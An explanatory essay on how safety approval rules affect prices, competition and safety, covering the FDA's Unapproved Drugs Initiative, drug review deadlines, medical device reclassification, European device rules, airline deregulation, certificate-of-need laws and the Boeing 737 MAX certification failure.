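Several thousand old drugs stayed on the American market without going through modern approval. In 2006 the FDA's Unapproved Drugs Initiative began pressing their makers to apply for approval or stop selling them. Companies had an incentive to apply because the first to win approval for a drug could expect a period without competition while the FDA removed unapproved versions. This was a useful experiment for economists because the active ingredient was the same before and after approval.

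The best-known case is colchicine, a gout remedy that doctors have used for more than two centuries. KFF Health News' *FDA Seeks a New Way to Review Old Drugs Without Causing Prices to Soar* puts the old price at about a dime a pill. After the FDA approved a branded version, Colcrys, in 2009 and ordered the others off the market, the price rose to about $4.50. U.S. Pharmacist (2020) reports a rise from less than 50 cents to an initial price of $5. RheumNow reports that the price to Medicaid, the public health programme for poorer Americans, rose from 24 cents in 2008 to $4.20 after adjustment for inflation and rebates. By each of these estimates, the price rose at least tenfold.

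The cost of testing cannot explain the price rise. As U.S. Pharmacist reports, the maker of Colcrys ran a one-week trial with 185 people and received three years of exclusive rights to sell the drug for acute gout. It also held patents until 2029. By 2020 the FDA had approved more than six independent generic versions, but Healio's *Colchicine prices remain high despite introduction of generics* (2020) reports that patients could buy only "authorised" generics, at prices set by brand-name companies. Competition later brought the price below $2, still many times the original. The main cause was the monopoly that came with approval, and a government could require the same tests without granting a monopoly.

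Colchicine was an extreme case. *Study Finds FDA Action on Unapproved Drugs Led to Higher Prices* (Mezher, 2017) summarises research on 34 drug classes affected by the initiative. Prices rose by a median of 37 percent in the 26 classes with usable data. Half of the classes had a shortage in the two years before FDA action or voluntary approval, and almost three-quarters had one in the two years after. The median shortage lengthened from 31 to 217 days. Companies won approval for drugs in 19 of the classes, but only two of those approvals relied on new clinical trials.

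The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the FDA, cited this research when it ended the initiative in November 2020. In its Federal Register notice, *Termination of the Food and Drug Administration's Unapproved Drugs Initiative* (2020), the department concluded that the initiative had raised prices and caused shortages but had produced very little new evidence. Six months later, under a new president, the department withdrew the notice and called it legally and factually inaccurate.

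The withdrawal, HHS's *Termination of the Food and Drug Administration's Unapproved Drugs Initiative* (2021), objects that the price study did not adjust for inflation. That is true, but inflation over four years would explain only a small part of a 37 percent rise. Its safety argument is stronger. The FDA had received reports of 93 deaths associated with unapproved quinine, and of 21 deaths among children under two who had taken medicines containing carbinoxamine, an antihistamine. The initiative removed the unapproved versions, and the approved ones came with proper warnings. By 2021 both drugs had several approved generic versions, so approval did not always create a lasting monopoly.

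A report that someone died after taking a drug does not prove that the drug caused the death, and nobody has calculated how many lives the initiative saved. It seems to have helped patients where an old drug was dangerous or badly labelled. But patients mostly got the same medicine at a higher price when doctors already understood the drug well, as with colchicine.

Occasionally the approved drug was better than the earlier version. KFF Health News reports that the manufacturer of L-cysteine, an intravenous nutrient for premature babies, removed potentially harmful metals from it before winning approval. The price rose from 24 cents to $8.24 a millilitre.

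Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, found that after the United States made generic drugs easier to approve in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. In Mulligan's model, cheaper generics also discouraged some innovation, but consumers gained more than they lost.

### Did approval make drugs safer?

The case for checking drugs before sale rests partly on disasters that a check would probably have prevented. In 1937 an American company dissolved an early antibiotic in a toxic liquid, and more than 100 people died. As HHS notes, an animal test or a search of the scientific journals would have revealed the danger, but the law required neither. Thirty-eight premature babies died in 1983 after hospitals gave them E-Ferol, an unapproved vitamin E injection. Doctors had used vitamin E injections for decades, but the new formula probably caused the deaths. Cases like this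 are a good reason to check each product, even when its main ingredient is familiar.

Such cases do not show how much testing is enough. The 1962 amendments mainly added a requirement to prove that drugs work, and a study that counts new drugs can't measure how many patients this requirement saved from useless or harmful treatment. There is more direct evidence on the narrower question of whether faster reviews lead to more approvals of dangerous drugs.

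In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Olson explains in *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* that the fee for an application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to $233,000 in 1996, and that the FDA spent most of the money on more staff. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002, and Berndt, Gottschalk and Philipson attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the 1992 law.

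The fees shortened the wait for all companies, but large firms seem to have kept their advantage, even though faster decisions ought to help start-ups most. Olson (2000), in *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms*, found that differences between companies mattered less to reviewers after 1992. Carpenter and colleagues found that the advantage of large firms was almost identical before and after the law. Carpenter's finding is probably the better guide, because Olson studied only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, and Carpenter and colleagues show that leaving out the others hides much of the advantage.

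Deadlines may also have made approved drugs less safe. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports Carpenter's view that the flaws in American drug review come from the 1992 law, not from greedy companies or incompetent officials. He and his co-authors found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in those last weeks were more likely to have serious safety problems later, such as a withdrawal from the market or a severe new warning. Reviewers probably ran out of time to ask all their questions.

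FDA officials disputed the analysis and said they could not reproduce it with the agency's own data. The results are also hard to interpret, since a drug may still be under review near its deadline because reviewers have doubts about it. Comparing such drugs with those approved shortly after their deadlines helps, since reviewers presumably had at least as many doubts about the later ones. Carpenter and other colleagues reported the same pattern in 2012. Research on whether shorter reviews in general lead to more side effects has had mixed results.

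The deadline research is a reasonable warning against forcing a decision on a fixed date, but reviews need not all be slow. A larger staff can shorten a review without skipping any questions. Sick people also suffer when a good drug arrives late, although nobody can name the patients whom earlier approval would have saved.

### Small firms today

Small firms are now developing most new drugs, so high testing costs have not simply driven them out. The US Congressional Budget Office reported in 2021 that companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue had more than 70 percent of the drugs in the final stage of human trials. Large companies still accounted for more than half of the new drugs approved since 2009.

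Small firms can afford the trials because investors pay for them. In the years after 1962, fewer than one in ten compounds that entered human trials became a product. A firm with one compound and a 10 percent chance of success will probably fail. But if an investor owns part of 20 such firms and their prospects are independent, the chance that all of them will fail is only about 12 percent, and one success may pay for the rest. The investor can also provide the money in stages and stop when a trial goes badly.

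The small firm need not bring its drug to market alone either. Carpenter and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which one company discovers a compound and licenses it to another for clinical trials. The second company pays an upfront fee and more as the drug passes agreed milestones, and a third company may sell it. A large company can also buy the small one outright, bringing the cash, sales force and long experience with the FDA that a start-up lacks.

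Thomas's findings are therefore compatible with the success of small firms today. Expensive approval made it harder for small companies to do everything themselves, but they could still enter by specialising in discovery. Advances in biotechnology and university research also helped them, so their growth does not show that approval was harmless.

The arrangement depends on the inventor having something to sell years before approval, such as a patent on a promising compound, which becomes more valuable with each successful trial. It also depends on having several possible buyers. If only one or two large companies can take a drug through its final trials, they can pay the inventor much less for it, and patients may still face a market with few sellers.

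## What happened when approval of medical devices was loosened or tightened?

Most research on drug approval concerns rules that became stricter. For medical devices, the FDA has also moved whole types of product into a lighter class of regulation. Economists can use these down-classifications to study whether new firms enter when approval gets easier, and whether more patients are harmed.

### Three classes of device

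Congress extended the FDA's authority over medical devices in 1976, and the agency sorts them into three classes by risk.

- Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors. Most makers only have to register their factory.
- Class II covers moderate-risk products, such as soft contact lenses for daily wear. The maker usually has to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and rarely needs clinical data.
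- Class III covers high-risk products, and new ones whose risks nobody understands well yet. The maker generally has to provide clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. Only about 2 percent of device types are in this class, but they account for a much larger share of spending.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, puts the average cost of FDA requirements at $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device. Both figures are rough because they come from a survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms, which reported their own costs and had an interest in lighter rules. Still, the gap between the classes is clearly large. The Class II process also delayed sales by an average of ten months.

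### More inventions and more firms

Rogers studied 12 cases in which the FDA moved a type of device from Class III to Class II, including soft contact lenses, spinal fusion implants and digital mammography machines. The study also covered the many types that the FDA moved from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998, such as hospital beds and ventilator tubing. Rogers left out moves from Class III that manufacturers had requested, because a company might ask for lighter rules just when it has something new to sell.

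The moves happened in different years, which can spoil an ordinary difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose contact lenses move in 1994 and mammography machines in 2010. A careless analysis might use lenses as the unaffected group for mammography, even though lens makers are still responding to their own move. Rogers therefore used a "stacked" design, with a separate set of data for each move. Each set holds one affected device type and some comparison types that kept their old class. Rogers then combined the sets and estimated

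Y = D + T + β × M,

where Y is an outcome such as the number of patents, D is the usual level for that type of device, and T is the general level for that year. M is 1 for an affected device after its move and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of the move. D and T are separate for each set, which means that lenses never serve as a yardstick for mammography.

The answer depends on good comparison devices, so Rogers tried three groups: devices with similar earlier records, devices that treat similar conditions, and devices that the FDA moved only later. For example, extended-wear contact lenses stayed in Class III when daily-wear lenses left it. The affected and unaffected devices had followed similar trends before the moves.

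The table gives Rogers's preferred estimates, which use the first comparison group. All figures are yearly averages for one type of device.

| Outcome | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: effect | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.25 | +11.62 | 16.46 | +10.35 |
| New firms applying to the FDA | 0.07 | +0.42 | no data | no data |
| Existing device firms new to the product line | 0.28 | +1.38 | no data | no data |
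| New firms filing patents | 3.87 | +6.36 | 7.45 | +5.38 |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.14 | −1.77 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | 0.21 | −0.43 |

After device types moved from Class III to Class II, patents and submissions of new devices rose by roughly 140 to 315 percent, depending on the measure and the comparison group. Later inventors also cited the new patents more often, so the patents were probably not trivial. When Rogers kept only patents that a language model judged to describe a regulated device, the increase was about two-thirds as large.

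The number of completely new firms applying to the FDA rose by 600 percent, but from a tiny base. For each type of device, a new firm arrived about once every 14 years before the change and about once every two years afterwards. About three firms that already sold other devices entered for every newcomer. In the patent data, by contrast, newcomers account for most of the growth, perhaps because many of them never bring their inventions to market themselves.

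Inexperienced firms responded most strongly. Among firms that had dealt with the FDA before, the least experienced quarter increased their submissions by about 850 percent and the most experienced quarter by about 50 percent. Part of this gap reflects the inexperienced firms' low starting rate, but it is still good evidence that Class III approval had been holding them back more. Most of the new firms also seem to have been independent. Rogers checked 20 new makers of spinal implants, and only one was a subsidiary.

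Moving devices from Class II to Class I had smaller effects. The number of new entrants rose by 72 percent. Rogers had to measure entry by patents because most Class I makers never apply to the FDA. The rise in total patents could be due to chance.

These moves also seem to have lowered prices. Rogers reports a 32 percent fall in the price of outpatient procedures that use the devices, but the underlying estimate is 0.32 on a logarithmic scale, which is a fall of about 27 percent. Many of these procedures are routine blood tests. The estimate covers only 15 types of device and relies on a language model to match procedures to devices. When professional medical coders did the matching, the fall was about 13 percent. Prices did not change noticeably after moves from Class III to II, even though many new firms entered the market.

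### Did more patients come to harm?

Rogers counted deaths, hospitalisations and life-threatening events in an FDA database of problem reports. Rogers estimated that hospitalisations after moves from Class II to Class I were 61 to 71 percent lower than they would have been without the move. Deaths also appeared to fall, but this was less certain.

The estimated fall of 1.77 is relative to the comparison devices. Reported hospitalisations could not have fallen by that much in absolute terms, because the table shows only 0.14 a year for each type of device before the move. Reports about the comparison devices rose steeply, while reports about the affected devices rose much less.

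Matthew Fiedler, a health policy researcher at the Brookings Institution, suggests a reason in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a set of slides on an earlier version of the study. The database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, the same year as many of the moves to Class I. If manufacturers had more reports to add about the comparison devices, the counts for those devices would have jumped for reasons unrelated to the moves. The similar trends in the moved and comparison devices before 1996 do little to rule this out, because the counts were close to zero for every device.

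Rogers accepts that the new reports probably exaggerated the immediate decline, but gives three reasons to think that safety did improve. Serious reports from hospitals and other sources also fell, although those sources had no such jump in coverage. For the devices that Rogers could link to medical procedures, the decline remained after adjusting for how often doctors used them. Recalls of the affected devices also fell by about half, beginning about seven years after the moves. The first two reasons are fairly strong, but the recall evidence is weaker because the data start in 2000, so nobody can check whether the two groups had similar recall rates before the moves.

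Moving these devices to Class I probably did not make them noticeably more dangerous, but whether it made them safer is much less certain.

The results for moves from Class III to II are more worrying. Rogers's preferred estimate is a rise of about three reported hospitalisations a year for each type of device. Estimates using the other two comparison groups are almost the same but could be due to chance. Some increase was likely because more patients were using the devices. Rogers could link too few devices to medical procedures to adjust for this, so we don't know whether the risk to each patient went up.

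Fiedler also doubts that the Class III results apply to the devices the FDA left in that class, because the ones it moved were very different. The agency had chosen them after years of evidence that lighter rules would be enough. In 1998 it likewise considered moving a Class II device to Class I only if nobody had reported a death from it in the preceding years. Rogers agrees that the estimates apply to the safer devices within each class. They are evidence of what happens when a regulator loosens the rules for products it has come to trust, but not of what would happen if it stopped reviewing devices such as pacemakers.

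### Liability and experience in place of review

Rogers offers two explanations for why lighter review might leave devices just as safe, or safer. The first is liability, meaning a manufacturer's duty to pay for injuries its product causes. In the early 1990s, a manufacturer whose Class II device had FDA clearance could often cite the clearance as a defence in court. Manufacturers of Class I devices had no clearance to cite. Moving a device to Class I therefore freed its manufacturer from review but exposed it to more lawsuits.

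Liability for damages gives large firms a stronger incentive to test their devices than it gives small ones. Suppose a device has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 million in damages, and a $200,000 test would remove the risk. A firm with $500 million in assets expects to lose $1 million without the test, so it pays for the test. A firm with $5 million in assets can lose only that amount before it goes bankrupt, so its expected loss is $50,000 and the test is not worth the money.

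Rogers found this pattern in the data. After devices moved to Class I, the largest firms became much more likely to file patents that mention safety, and serious events fell less among small firms. Rogers suggests that small manufacturers could be required to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer would check their safety and charge them accordingly. That might work, but the premiums would restore some of the burden that the lighter rules had lifted from small firms.

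In 2015, the FDA moved more than 200 further types of device from Class II to Class I. Courts had already weakened the Class II defence, so the move hardly changed manufacturers' liability. Serious events and recalls did not change detectably, but the number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years. Rogers concludes that liability, rather than competition or innovation, caused the earlier improvement.

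But we would also expect the 2015 result if the earlier improvement came mostly from the change in reporting, since no such change happened in 2015. Timing also casts doubt on the liability explanation. The Supreme Court weakened the defence for Class II devices in 1996, the year of the first big batch of moves, so manufacturers' liability would probably have risen even if their devices had stayed in Class II. The 2015 moves better support the simpler conclusion that after the FDA stopped reviewing many low-risk devices before sale, more firms entered and safety did not get measurably worse.

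The second explanation is experience. When a type of device is new, nobody knows all the ways it can fail, and a test before sale may reveal some of them. After several decades, engineers have seen most of the failures and written standards to prevent them. Rogers found that safety results were better for types of device that had existed longer when the FDA moved them to a lower class. On average, the estimated effect on safety changed from harmful to beneficial at about 30 years for moves from Class III to II and about 63 years for moves from Class II to I.

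Applying this threshold mechanically would be a mistake. It would loosen the rules for most Class III device types, since more than 80 percent of current ones are over 30 years old. The threshold comes from a small number of devices that the FDA had already judged suitable for lighter rules. When Rogers used the number of serious events instead of their share of all reports, the link with age was weaker and could have been due to chance. Age is also only a proxy for how well a device is understood. An old type of device can still be dangerous, and a manufacturer can give it a new material or new software that fails in unfamiliar ways.

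### How much testing did heart stents need?

Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, small tubes that hold open narrowed arteries of the heart. Thorough testing of these devices seems to have been worth the cost. Stents are Class III devices, and manufacturers kept bringing out new versions during the study period, 2004 to 2013.

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies certified that a stent was safe. In the United States, the FDA also required evidence that it was effective, which often meant a large clinical trial. Stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier on average. European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Four-fifths of the European products never reached the United States, but those products made up only 23 percent of the stents that European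 doctors used.

American doctors had much better evidence about the stents they could get. Manufacturers had published a clinical trial for 85 percent of FDA-approved stents, and these trials averaged 1,313 patients. For stents available only in Europe, the figures were 20 percent and 280 patients. If one patient in ten has a complication, a trial of 280 patients would typically estimate that rate to within about 3.5 percentage points, and a trial of 1,313 to within about 1.6.

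More evidence is useful only if doctors learn from it. Grennan and Town measured this learning by tracking which stents European hospitals used. Many stents were on sale in Europe while their manufacturers tested them in American trials, but others never entered one. At launch, doctors seemed about equally unsure of both groups. Over time, hospitals' use of the stents in American trials increased and became steadier, while their use of the others did neither.

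If doctors had been learning from everyday use, hospitals should have settled on a view of both groups. Grennan and Town therefore attribute the difference to the trials. They found almost no learning from use, which they find unsurprising because nobody in Europe systematically recorded which stent each patient received and what happened afterwards.

They then modelled how much doctors and patients would pay to avoid an uncertain product, and used the model to compare trials of different lengths. A longer trial reduces the risk of using an inferior stent, but it costs more, delays good stents and keeps some off the market. In the model, the best European trials would have been at least 16 or 17 months longer than the EU required. Trials of that length would have raised total surplus, the combined gain to patients and manufacturers, by 3 to 7 percent. American requirements were statistically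 indistinguishable from the best policy.

Europe also benefited from American testing that it didn't require itself. If the United States had tested as little as Europe did, European welfare would have been 6.4 percent lower. If Europe had required no testing at all, its stent market would have shrunk significantly. This supports Akerlof's argument that buyers stay away when they can't tell good products from bad ones, and it means approval can enlarge a market even though it reduces the number of products.

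Both regions required stents to be safe, so the study can't show what would happen without a safety rule. Its estimate of the best amount of evidence about effectiveness covers only one product in one decade. Grennan and Town also used simplified assumptions about which firms would enter under each policy, so their results provide little evidence about whether small manufacturers suffered most.

Better monitoring after sale could replace some of the testing before sale. Grennan and Town estimate that if doctors could learn as much from ordinary use as from trials, at no extra cost, welfare would rise by 15 to 18 percent. This is an upper limit, because monitoring costs money.

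### Why pioneers waited longer

Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first high-risk device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in approval than those that followed. This implies about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimates that the extra wait costs a company at least 7 percent of what it spends on developing and launching such a device. By contrast, the first company to treat a disease with a new drug tends to get faster approval than later ones.

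Approval times were largely unrelated to how novel the technology was, so the difficulty of judging new technology does not seem to explain why pioneers wait longer. Approval times appeared to be shorter where the FDA had published guidelines. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software*, a later study, draws on Stern's distinction between uncertainty about how the product works and uncertainty about what the application should contain. The FDA can reduce the second kind just by writing down what it wants to see.

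Without such guidance, the pioneer has to work out the requirements with the regulator, and its rivals learn from the result without doing that work. A rich company can afford this more easily than a start-up. The Smith School of Business reports in *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation* that Stern found smaller firms were less likely to be pioneers. This is consistent with firms short of money avoiding the extra delay, although small firms may have other reasons to stay away from new kinds of device.

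Besides protecting firms already in the market, a slow, unclear approval process therefore makes being first less attractive for everyone, especially small firms, which may wait for a larger company to go first. Published guidance is an unusually good remedy because it can shorten the wait for approval without lowering the standard.

### Europe tightens its rules

In 2017 the EU adopted two stricter laws, the Medical Device Regulation and a companion law for diagnostic tests. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev, 2026) reports that the new rules require stronger clinical evidence, cover more software and put many existing products in higher risk classes. Manufacturers also have to keep collecting safety data after a device goes on sale.

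Existing devices needed new certificates too, so they were not permanently exempt from the new rules. But fewer notified bodies could issue certificates under the new rules than under the old ones, and applications piled up. The EU has repeatedly extended its deadlines to avoid shortages. The highest-risk existing devices now have until the end of 2027, and most others until the end of 2028, if their makers applied in time.

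The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, found in its own evaluation that certification was too complex and costly, that countries applied the rules inconsistently, and that the rules had unintentionally harmed competitiveness and patient care. There are still no regular official statistics on how long certification takes. From 2028, each notified body must publish its median certification time and cost every year.

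For now, the main figures come from a 2024 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, in which manufacturers reported an average of 19 to 22 months to certify a device. Companies chose whether to take part, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, so the average could overstate the typical wait. But Azamatov and colleagues note that the survey's figures for the separate stages add up to about 24 months for one common route at large companies, so the reported total may be too low in some cases.

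The survey does not show that small companies consistently wait longer. For one part of the process, their applications spent about three months in the queue before review, compared with six for large companies. The review itself took 14.3 months for small companies and 13.7 for large ones. Small firms' main disadvantage is probably cost. Azamatov and colleagues point out that compliance costs grow with the number of product families rather than with revenue. A small firm with five specialised products may need nearly as much paperwork as a large firm with five bestsellers.

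The same arithmetic explains why some manufacturers have withdrawn low-volume products. If a new certificate costs €200,000 and a device earns €30,000 a year, its maker may drop it even if it is safe. Nobody has published a reliable count of these withdrawals. The EU's new device database became compulsory only in May 2026, so it can't show which devices had already been withdrawn.

Large companies have been buying small ones while these rules took effect, but this began before 2017 and had other causes. Azamatov and colleagues found no study that separates the effect of the rules from those other causes. The European evidence is therefore good on delays but weak on whether the rules protect established firms. It is also weak on safety, because nobody has yet measured whether the stricter rules prevented injuries.

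Manufacturer surveys suggest that companies now launch more of their new devices outside the EU first. In the period that Grennan and Town studied, European patients usually got new stents before Americans did.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform that would set legal time limits for certification and create faster routes for breakthrough devices and devices that treat rare conditions. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved most of the proposal with some changes (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). National governments must also agree before the reform becomes law.

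A separate regulation already sets time limits, which will apply from February 2027. It allows 30 days to accept an application, 120 to audit the manufacturer's quality system, 90 to assess the technical documents and 20 to issue a decision, according to Azamatov and colleagues. The total is 260 days if the stages run one after another, excluding permitted interruptions. But if notified bodies remain short of staff, they may meet the deadlines by rejecting more applications or examining them less carefully, much as Carpenter and colleagues suspected FDA reviewers did when a deadline was close.

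TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warns that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Both the association, whose members sell such checks, and the manufacturers who complain about the cost have a financial interest in the issue.

### Which devices need strict approval?

Rogers seems to disagree with Grennan and Town about strict approval, but they studied very different products. Most of the devices the FDA moved to a lighter class were either low-risk or familiar after years of use. Stents were high-risk, new versions kept arriving, and doctors learned almost nothing about their quality from everyday use. A trial of a new stent therefore produced knowledge that nobody would otherwise have had, whereas another review of a hospital bed probably produced very little.

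Liability also works better for hospital beds than for stents. If a bed collapses, the patient knows what happened and whom to sue. If a stent is slightly worse than its rivals, a few more patients will have heart attacks, but no patient can easily show that the stent was the cause. The threat of lawsuits then gives the manufacturer little reason to improve the stent, however large the company is.

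This is an argument for strict approval of new, high-risk devices, with lighter rules once there is good evidence about how they fail. But the rules don't loosen automatically. The FDA took nearly ten years to announce that it would move daily-wear soft contact lenses out of Class III, largely because the evidence it needed was in manufacturers' confidential applications. As long as that evidence stayed secret, any new rival had to pay for the same approval process those manufacturers had already completed.

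## What do aviation and nuclear power show, where one failure can kill many people?

A badly designed airliner can kill hundreds of people in a minute and a reactor accident can endanger a whole region, whereas a bad stent harms one patient at a time. Both industries have strict safety licensing. In the United States, governments removed economic controls on both but left the safety rules in place, which makes them unusually useful test cases.

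### Two kinds of permission to fly

Until 1978, an American airline needed two kinds of permission to fly between states. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could serve which routes and controlled their fares. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judged whether the aircraft, crews and maintenance were safe. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out the Board's control over routes and fares but kept the FAA's safety approval.

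Even before deregulation, the board had no power over flights within a single state, so Pacific Southwest Airlines could set its own fares in California while obeying the FAA's safety rules. It charged roughly half as much as airlines did on interstate routes of similar length.

After 1978, newcomers such as People Express entered the market, discount fares spread, and air travel grew quickly. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated that fares in 1993 were about a fifth lower than they would have been under the old controls.

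Airline deregulation doesn't seem to have made flying more dangerous, though many people feared that airlines would skimp on safety to make up for lower fares. The economist Nancy Rose reviewed the evidence in *Fear of Flying?* (1991). Among the established airlines, accidents per million flights fell by 54 percent between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71 percent, when we would expect them to have risen if airlines had cut back on maintenance. However, accident rates had been falling for decades and stayed close to the old trend after 1978, so deregulation probably didn't cause the improvement.

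The newcomers' own safety record was mixed. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of death was about 1 in 12 million flights on an established jet airline and 1 in 870,000 on a new one. The higher risk reflects three fatal crashes, one each at three of the 19 new airlines. Most studies that counted all accidents, including non-fatal ones, found newcomers no worse than established airlines. One study found that their accident rate was less than half the established airlines' rate, and suggested that the FAA was watching newly certified airlines more closely.

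While the government was deregulating routes and fares, the FAA tightened its safety rules for commuter airlines, which fly small planes on short routes. From 1978 it required better-qualified pilots, more training and stricter maintenance. Passenger deaths per million boardings then fell by more than half, mostly in the kinds of accident the rules addressed. The rules probably helped, but they can't be credited with the whole fall, because jet airlines had a similar fall in accidents without them.

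Cheaper flights may also have saved lives on the roads. One study that Rose describes estimated that deregulation led Americans to drive 43 billion fewer miles a year, preventing about 1,700 road deaths annually. Rose thinks the shift from cars to planes was much smaller, but even a fifth of the estimated shift would have saved more than 300 lives a year. That is more than the number of passengers who died on American airlines in any of the preceding ten years. A safety rule that makes flying more expensive can therefore increase road deaths if it leads people to drive instead.

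### Are poorer airlines less safe?

If a licence reduces the profits of small firms, those firms may have less to spend on safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, looked for such a link in the records of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Accidents are rare, so Rose used a model suited to counts of rare events:

expected accidents = D × exp(b × m + other factors),

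where D is the number of flights, m is the airline's operating profit margin in the previous year, and b is the effect to estimate. Using the previous year's profit avoids confusing cause and effect, since a crash also reduces profits. The other factors included the length of flights, the airline's experience and the calendar year.

The estimate of b was about −0.97. A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in these data, was associated with 7 percent fewer accidents. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it does not just reflect some airlines having managers who are good at both profit and safety.

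Among the smaller airlines in the study, the estimates of b ranged from about −2.0 to −2.8. At those values, a ten-point fall in the margin raises expected accidents by 23 to 32 percent. The study found no clear link between margin and accidents for the largest airlines. This difference between large and small airlines could be due to chance in the case of accidents, but it was much clearer in reports of lesser hazards.

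A later study of 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007, summarised by Brigham Young University, found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Airlines close to a profit target may be the most tempted to save on safety. Neither study shows that regulation itself made small airlines dangerous. Rose suggested that the FAA could direct more of its inspections to the airlines whose safety depends most on their finances.

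Rose's review offers rather weak evidence that passengers punish unsafe airlines enough to make inspection less important. Across 62 fatal accidents, the airline's share price fell by an average of only 1.3 percent on the next trading day. Passengers hardly reacted to a crash under the old controls, and after 1978 they seem to have reacted a little, for about two months.

The best evidence that aircraft makers are punished for crashes comes from a DC-10 crash in Chicago in 1979. Shares of the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, fell by about 10 percent in four days, and by another 10 percent when the FAA withdrew the DC-10's certificate and grounded the whole fleet. Investors may have feared action by the regulator more than the loss of customers.

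### The big airlines return

The American airline market became concentrated despite free entry. Eight large airlines merged into four between 2008 and 2013, and these four now have about three-quarters of the market, as the journalist Joel Rose (2026) reports in *Airline consolidation now rules the skies. Has it been good for passengers?* The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says there are fewer major airlines today than at any time since 1978.

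Passengers have done better than one would expect from that count. GAO's *Airline Competition* (2026) reports that average fares in 2024, including baggage and booking-change fees, were 15 percent lower than in 2007 after inflation. It also reports that, in the strongest studies, fares rose by 1 to 8 percent on routes where a merger removed a competitor. The average number of serious competitors rose from 4.0 to 4.6 on the busiest routes, because very cheap airlines had expanded, but fell from 3.4 in 2007 to 2.9 in 2022 on the quietest routes.

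Airlines, analysts and academics told GAO about five main influences on competition: access to airports, credit-card reward schemes, cheap "basic economy" tickets, international alliances and how easily customers can compare prices. Safety certification was not among them. At some hub airports, the dominant airline can veto or delay an expansion that would make room for rivals. An airline can also hold on to a gate by running just enough flights to satisfy its lease. In December 2025, Spirit Airlines sold two gates in Chicago to American Airlines for $15 million each.

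Spirit, one of the low-cost airlines that had kept fares down, has since gone out of business, according to GAO's *How Airline Mergers and Competition Impact Passengers?* (2026). GAO's fare figures end in 2024, so they don't show what happened to fares on Spirit's routes after it closed. Even so, almost half a century of airline experience is good evidence that strict safety certification can coexist with vigorous competition, and that an industry can become concentrated for reasons unrelated to its safety licence.

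### Hospitals that must prove a need

American hospitals offer another test of limits based on need. In about two-thirds of states, a company must get a "certificate of need" before it opens or adds certain health facilities or services. State officials ask whether the area needs another heart surgery unit, for example, and existing hospitals can often object. Congress encouraged these laws in 1974 because it thought surplus hospital beds raised costs. It withdrew its support in the 1980s, and some states then repealed their laws.

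The laws could also make surgery safer, because surgeons who operate often tend to get better results, and spreading the same patients among more hospitals gives each team less practice. A study of older heart bypass patients in the 1990s found higher death rates in states without these laws. But a 2009 study by Vivian Ho and colleagues, which followed states over time, found that deaths after bypass surgery fell faster for a while in states that dropped the requirement, even though more hospitals began to offer the operation. The second study is more convincing because it measures the change within each state.

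Pennsylvania's repeal of its need test in 1996 suggests how this could happen. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Jonathan Kolstad found that new heart surgery programmes shifted operations toward better surgeons. The cost of setting up the extra programmes roughly cancelled out the gain. The need test protected existing hospitals without clearly protecting patients. A state worried about inexperienced surgeons could set a minimum standard of experience directly.

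### When the manufacturer does the checking

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate from the FAA for each new design. The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so Congress lets it delegate some of the work to a unit inside the company. The unit's members examine designs and approve documents on the FAA's behalf, while the company pays their salaries. This arrangement saves time and uses the people who know the aircraft best. It also favours established firms, because a company normally needs a record of working with the FAA before it can have such a unit.

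Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS before the first crash.

According to the House transportation committee's 2020 report, minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting recorded a worry that presenting MCAS as a new function would bring more certification work and more pilot training. Boeing had a strong reason to avoid the training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA approved of the plan to play down MCAS. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of respondents in that role said they had felt undue pressure.

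Delegation was only part of the failure. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other enough. Boeing also made MCAS more powerful late in development, and key FAA officials did not know about the change. More government engineers might have caught the problem, but only if they had seen the whole design.

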